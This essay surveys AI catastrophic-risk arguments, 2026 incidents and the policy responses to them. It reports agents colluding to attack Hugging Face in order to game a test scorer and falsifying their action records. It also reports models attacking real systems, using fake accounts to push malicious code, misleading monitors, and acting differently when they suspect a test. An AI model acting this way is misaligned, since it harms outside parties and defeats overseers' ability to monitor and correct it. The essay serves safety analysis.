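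Oversight has to keep working, but it depends on people and devices that sometimes fail. If the risk of failure is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 per cent over a decade but 63 per cent over a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues are concerned with survival over a few thousand years, a much harder test than Carlsmith's period, which ends in 2070. Oversight that is too unreliable to be permanent could still protect people for long enough to develop something better.

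If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25 per cent. It falls to 0.01 per cent if each layer has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and rises to about 66 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. Cappelen and colleagues think 5 per cent is a reasonable minimum for the chance of destruction. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance of preventing destruction must still give alignment or oversight more than a 75 per cent chance to keep the total below 5 per cent.

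Like Carlsmith's figures, these failure rates are conditional. If each layer instead fails half the time when considered alone, the chance that all four fail is 6.25 per cent if the failures are independent, and 50 per cent if the layers always fail together, in which case the last three add nothing. The true figure could easily lie between the two. Suppose competition is equally likely to be fierce, with each layer failing 90 per cent of the time, or mild, with each failing 10 per cent of the time, and that failures are otherwise independent. Each layer still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is about 33 per cent.

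Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to technical methods alone. Ten independent methods that each fail 10 per cent of the time are far better than one method that fails 1 per cent of the time, because all ten would fail together in only one in ten billion cases. If the ten always failed together, they would fail 10 per cent of the time, and the single method would be better.

Dung and Mai then compared the weaknesses of seven alignment methods. The methods that are easiest to add to today's models, such as training on human or AI feedback, share nearly all of their weaknesses. These methods could all fail if a model pretended to be aligned early in training, for example, or if judging an answer were not much easier than producing it. Six of the seven could fail if a model behaved well in training but generalised dangerously to new situations. They found a better combination in debate, where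 two models expose each other's errors before a judge, and representation engineering, which detects and alters concepts inside a model. Each could work in most of the cases where the other would fail, but nobody has shown that the two can work together in a leading model. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly uncertain, but it suggests that research on a less reliable method can be more useful than further work on a familiar one, if the two fail for different reasons.

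### Could people simply stop along the way?

A popular argument for optimism holds that AI would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity, and that people could intervene at any of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from public statements. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof computer is simply not to build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, said in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn it off, although he has since become more worried about malicious use.

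The formal version of the argument has five checkpoints: building a superintelligence, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving the superintelligence access to weapons of mass destruction, and keeping the ability to shut it down. The premise is that people have an opportunity to intervene at each one, and the conclusion is that they can prevent the catastrophe.

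Swoboda and colleagues find the last four checkpoints unconvincing because all four come after somebody has built the superintelligence. A superintelligence would, by definition, plan, persuade and find security flaws far better than people. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. Power grids and banks might also come to depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would do enormous damage.

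That reply holds for a finished superintelligence, but it is weaker for the systems that come before one. If capabilities grow gradually, people may meet systems that try to avoid being shut down but aren't yet good enough to succeed. The later checkpoints could work against those systems, which is roughly how Carlsmith expected people to gain practice. The checkpoints would be of little use if AI passed through that range of ability in a few weeks.

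Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint is more promising, but they see two obstacles. Developers would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, but new abilities often surprise them and their tools for looking inside models can give misleading results. They would also have to cooperate, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed in 2023. Companies have since become slightly more open to slowing down. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace, though that falls far short of agreeing not to build a superintelligence.

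The argument also shows only that people would have opportunities to stop, which may well mean that they *can* prevent a catastrophe, but not that they *will*. The same companies and governments would decide at every checkpoint, with the same reasons to continue, so five opportunities may be little better than one.

### Could safety work make the damage worse?

Preventing one AI disaster might make a later, worse one more likely. *AI Survival Stories* describes a scenario in which a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned development in time. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, and they acknowledge that disasters often don't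 lead to bans. For example, cars kill more than a million people a year, and air pollution kills about seven million.

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne develop this into a general argument against safety work. They imagine a rock climber four feet up a cliff that she is certain to fall from, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

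The version about AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, meaning an event that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen at some point. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. The third is that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that people shouldn't do things they expect to make matters worse. Together, these premises imply that people shouldn't work on AI safety.

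The paper presents this as a puzzle and invites readers to find the faulty premise. The first premise is the obvious candidate. Suppose that without safety work, AI will certainly cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and that with safety work, any disaster would come later and kill 50,000. If the later disaster is also certain, safety work leads to 40,000 more deaths. But if safety work makes the disaster only 10 per cent likely, the expected number of deaths falls to 5,000. In this example, safety work is worth doing as long as it brings the chance of disaster below 20 per cent.

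Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that much. They argue that every measure depends on fallible people and equipment, that precise protection is harder than random damage, and that even if safety usually keeps up with danger, it will sometimes fall behind. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make a disaster certain within any particular period. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that nobody should be completely confident of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligence might just ignore people.

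Another weakness is that the argument counts only the first failure. The authors themselves give a counterexample, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier but is obviously still right, because 2,000 fewer people die in total. They reply that real cases are less clear, since losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. That is possible, but it has to be shown case by case, and it is a much weaker claim than the original conclusion.

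The argument also assumes that all safety work is like chalk. The authors concede that handles fixed to the cliff might be a great idea, because the climber could grab them while falling as well as while climbing. Some existing methods do resemble chalk. Dung and Mai note that training on human feedback makes models more useful as well as safer, which helps companies sell them and pay for the next generation. Methods for limiting the damage from a failure are closer to handles, although Cappelen and colleagues warn that these too could encourage developers to move faster. A test that reveals a dangerous model could work like a handle if its developers respond by withholding the model, or like chalk if they fix the visible fault and train a more powerful one.

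## What do tests and incidents show about present systems?

In 2026, AI developers received several warnings about their own models, some from planned tests and others from tests that went wrong. The largest was the Hugging Face incident, which Coxon thought had made the public more willing to listen to him.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. About 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for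 which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Both models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products normally have.

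The agents were trying to pass the test. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular flaw, but ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They soon had the right answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

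OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Others ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. No person had told them to do any of this. It looks like a small case of the instrumental convergence that Carlsmith's argument relies on.

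The incident also bears on Thorstad's objection that writers merely assume a system could understand the reasons against a harmful act and not be moved by them. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. OpenAI describes an agent that wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

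None of this comes close to trying to disempower humanity. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, but the investigators found only small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer. In a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, although that question matters most for stronger systems.

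The more troubling finding about today's systems is how long people took to notice what the agents were doing, even though the agents hardly tried to hide it. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May. One team at OpenAI saw some of this late that month, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know what it meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the messages, but the agents were communicating again by 8 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own models only after the company's own alarm went off on 19 July.

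METR's findings have their own limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that the copies had deliberately misreported something. OpenAI also set the period investigated and could remove confidential details, though METR states that it marked any important removals.

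### Anthropic changes its explanation

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the internet connected.

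| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs, and took data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
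| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test environment. On this view, the models behaved reasonably given what they had been told, and the remedy was to fix the connection. Anthropic also noted with some optimism that only the newest of the three models stopped.

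Six weeks later, the day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew much of this. It disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, and named two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

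Researchers altered the evidence available to Mythos 5 and restarted it from points within the original run. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it attacked about as often as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish. The research model that had stopped carried on attacking in most re-runs, so its restraint may have been luck.

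A model's faulty reasoning can also mislead a monitor that checks it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that nothing was real misled the monitor too. The filters on Anthropic's public models, however, would have blocked all three of the original incidents, and a new system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

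Some findings were reassuring. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In the four incidents, the models worked alone, pursued only the task they had been given and did not try to hide what they were doing. But Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its checks before release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests before release, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents.

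The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise in July, so a misconfigured connection can't explain what happened. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

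In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the worst. So the fault isn't limited to one developer, and it exists in models that companies already sell.

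### A familiar security problem or an early sign?

Computer security experts have seen intruders escape from one system into another many times. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, published in Scientific American three days after Coxon's resignation, contrasts their view with that of Coxon and Hubinger, who see the break-ins as early signs of a possible catastrophe. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that "the current incidents that we've had have generally been security incidents". Dinaburg made no prediction about the future. He thought alignment looked much harder than security, so he suggested starting with better security, which people already know how to improve.

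Anthropic's assessment supports him on one point, since the company believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if it had isolated the test environments properly. A developer that hasn't isolated its test environments should fix that first, whatever it thinks about the psychology of its models.

Hall points out that existing defences were developed against human attackers, who have to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, told him that thousands of agents working together would eventually find a way through. OpenAI's experience in July fits her description, because the repair of 5 July kept the agents from communicating for only about three days. But the repair was not a fair test of what good security can do, since the people who made it didn't know what they were defending against.

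The two views are compatible for present systems. Better isolation would have prevented these incidents, and the models' own behaviour turned a faulty test into a break-in. The views differ over stronger systems. If security can improve as quickly as models do, the incidents are a painful lesson in how to contain them. If it can't, isolation will eventually fail, and the outcome will depend on what the model does once it is out. The incidents show that 2026 models could not be relied on to stop, but they don't show how well people will contain a model that is better at finding flaws than any security team, because nobody has had to do so yet.

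### Have newer models improved?

The best evidence that developers can correct such behaviour comes from models released since. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published its malicious package. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, and another new model, Claude Opus 5, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning, which may explain part of the fall.

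In another test, Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, to see whether they would try to access credentials or files outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came with Opus 5.5 in September.

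Mythos 5.2 is also more capable than the models before it. METR (2026) tested it before release and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. Yet the rate fell by more than 90% within months, when it should have risen if ability alone made models more reckless. This is some evidence for Amodei's view that the risk depends on what developers do.

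The remaining 3.1 per cent matters because companies run models on a very large scale. In 10,000 situations like those in the test, Mythos 5.2 would go out of bounds about 310 times, compared with 3,900 for Mythos 5. Ordinary users would rarely create such situations, and most of the 310 violations would probably do little damage. But a 3 per cent failure rate would be intolerable in a system that could cause a catastrophe in a single attempt.

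### Why a model's suspicions weaken the evidence

The larger difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test. A model that recognises a test may behave as its testers want and differently elsewhere, so the results may not show how it usually behaves. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases.

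A simple calculation shows what this could do to the 3.1 per cent. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96 per cent of Anthropic's scenarios and went out of bounds in 1.6 per cent of those. Suppose that in the other 4 per cent, where it suspected nothing, it went out of bounds 39 per cent of the time, exactly as often as Mythos 5 did overall. The average would be:

```
0.96 × 1.6% + 0.04 × 39% = 3.1%
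```

A model that had learned to be careful only when it might be under test could therefore produce the same headline figure as one that had improved everywhere. The rates in this example are invented, and nothing suggests they are the true ones. The 96 per cent comes from a different test.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. In its own audits, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings, and scored how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored high enough to connect that awareness with a particular choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how common this was but saying little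 about whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A model that thinks its testers are judging it may behave better than usual, but one that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse, because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. The 30 per cent may therefore overstate how often they would do harm in reality, and the 3.1 per cent may understate it.

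The two organisations that studied the UK incident agree that newer models attacked less often, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the decline. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 also excused its attacks on real systems as part of a simulation.

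AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes findings at OpenAI similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI also watches its models during training and in everyday use inside the company. Observing models in ordinary use partly avoids the problem, because a model has less reason to think that a real request is a test. But it depends on monitors, and the UK institute's testing suggests that several of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening.

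Evaluation awareness makes good test results from today's models less reliable, but still useful. It is a much bigger obstacle with stronger models. A system that behaved well only until it had a chance to do otherwise, as Carlsmith feared, would have good reason to pass the tests. Nobody has shown that a present model is doing this, but as models get better at recognising tests, a good score will be weaker evidence against it.

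### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judges that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that their known misalignment should do little harm. Anthropic also thinks it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because of its tests. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

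The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is absent, and evaluation awareness makes that claim the hardest to check. The report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

In its *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk was low as of July 2026. It based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Examples that the public version leaves out also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

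This supports Hubinger's remark that the risk from present models is low, and it comes from outsiders who had seen confidential material and were plainly willing to criticise. But it gives little reason to expect the risk to stay low. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a 20 per cent chance that such a model would be dangerously misaligned, and a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 0.1 per cent. If a later model has a 50 per cent chance of being capable enough and nothing else improves, the risk is 5 per cent. Reliable alignment and safeguards would give developers some protection against stronger models, whereas the protection from limited capability ends once models become capable enough.

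There is no sign that they have disappeared yet. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, the step at which Hubinger expects the danger to grow quickly. But METR's assessment of the overall risk applied to July, and by November METR was describing a substantially stronger model.

### Help for people who want to do harm

A model can be dangerous without being misaligned, because it can do exactly what a malicious person asks. The fear that developers discuss most is that AI will help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon.

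Many studies of AI's biological risks only ask models exam questions, which don't test the practical skill that laboratory work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with help from AI and some without. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed a core set of biology tasks.

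That is good news about the models of mid-2025, though a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. If 10 per cent of people could complete a task unaided and AI doubled this to 20 per cent, a trial with 76 people in each group would fail to find a significant difference more often than not. The result also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might gain more from the same advice because they already have the practical skills.

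The trial also doesn't cover the models of late 2026. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, but couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to make a new kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives it the same rating, and Anthropic added extra safeguards against biological misuse to both models. These ratings are a developer's judgement from its own tests, so they are weaker evidence than a laboratory trial of the same models would be. But anyone who uses the existing trial to dismiss the danger is relying on results from models that were more than a year out of date by late 2026.

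AI's effect on computer security is already easy to measure. The same skill that helps an attacker find a flaw helps a defender repair it. By mid-November 2026 researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also finds that the share of flaws that attackers actually exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400.

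Maintainers are not repairing software flaws as fast as AI models find them. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent of the total had been marked as fixed. Some of the reports were probably recent, and the true share could be higher because maintainers may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the list. Large companies can move faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, as Krebs on Security reported that month in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

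This gap is a problem with today's systems, so the case for closing it doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence. It would also matter if a stronger model escaped, because the model could exploit any known flaw that hadn't been repaired. More capable models will find flaws faster, but someone has to write each repair, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Unless AI speeds up that work as well, the list of unrepaired flaws will keep growing.

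## Can companies and governments act in time?

Repairing software, securing test environments and improving alignment all take time, and in 2026 AI companies were releasing stronger models every few months. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down. He thought that if researchers had "an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reached critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining that extra time is a useful standard for judging what companies and governments have done since.

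People disagree about how long companies and governments have to act. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face, and just as misaligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. If either man is right, a law that takes effect in 2028 may come too late. Legislators would have far longer if the experts whose median date for AGI was 2050 are right.

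### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's September 2026 plan had three steps. In the first, every company building frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would admit embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors, from METR for example, who work inside the company with employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.

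The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that such agreements can be verified. Amodei wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Lifland (2026) quotes much of the wording in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

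| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside assessors roughly the access its employees have |
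| A speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones |
| Pacing | Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match |

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for outside testers to examine them for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could then stop a company from deploying a model that failed. By November, he wanted the government to be able to stop training and internal use as well if a model posed an unacceptable risk. This change is important because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

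Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, supports the assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators. He expects endless argument over which models to block, because nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to settle it. He still thinks the government should have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

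### An accord without legal force

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general.

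The accord describes four layers of controls and audits. A company should monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and afterwards, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outsider should assess the same controls. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

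These measures are sensible, and some address faults that the incidents exposed. A team responsible for checking the monitoring might have told OpenAI's managers in early July what the agents' messages to one another meant. A board committee could help when managers ignore a warning. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

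A company can ignore the accord without breaking the law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says governments might one day turn the measures into law. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

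The federal government had already chosen a voluntary approach in June. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes an executive order that set up a pre-release review of frontier models and lets companies decline it.

### What state and European law requires

The binding rules come from American states and the European Union. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the duties in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers the audits Illinois will require.

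| Law | When it applies | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
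| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of sales.

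Amodei, whose company supported all three state laws, calls them transparency legislation and says it is time to go beyond that. The laws make companies disclose what they do, which gives regulators and researchers something to check. A reporting deadline only helps once a company knows that something has happened. New York's might have been useful in July, but OpenAI didn't trace the attacking agents to its own models until six days after Hugging Face had cut them off.

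The Commission has the strongest powers of the four, because it can inspect a model and restrict its sale in Europe. It is less clear whether those powers cover tests that a company runs on its own premises. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that escaped from test environments. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, Europe can keep a dangerous model off its market but can't regulate the period before release, when the worst incidents so far took place.

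### What the companies did on their own

OpenAI has stopped some of its training twice. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week halt in August to reinforcement learning on models OpenAI intended to release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. In late September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October.

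OpenAI used the pause to test its own defences. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems and barred its frontier training from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

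During the pause OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

The September pause led to real repairs, but OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but as of late October they had not verified this. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI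 Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. No security incident had prompted the delay, and he was willing to extend it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

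### How six weeks can shrink to days

Lifland's group put the delay into its model of AI progress and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The 42-day delay sets Anthropic's progress back by less than 42 days, mainly because the company postponed one training run and carried on with its research. Its staff and existing models can go on finding better ways to train AI, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. The main loss is the new model's help with that research. If the model would have made research 5 per cent faster, getting it 42 days late loses 5 per cent of 42 days, or about two days' work. If it would have made research 50 per cent faster, the loss would be 21 days. These percentages are invented, and the group's model is much more complicated, but they illustrate why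 a delay has little effect when the latest model is only slightly better than the one before.

Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days measure different things. Customers may get the new model six weeks late, which matters to a company with close rivals. The delay could also make that model safer, especially if Anthropic needed the time to set up security against theft before the weights existed. But it gives the world almost no extra time before dangerous systems arrive.

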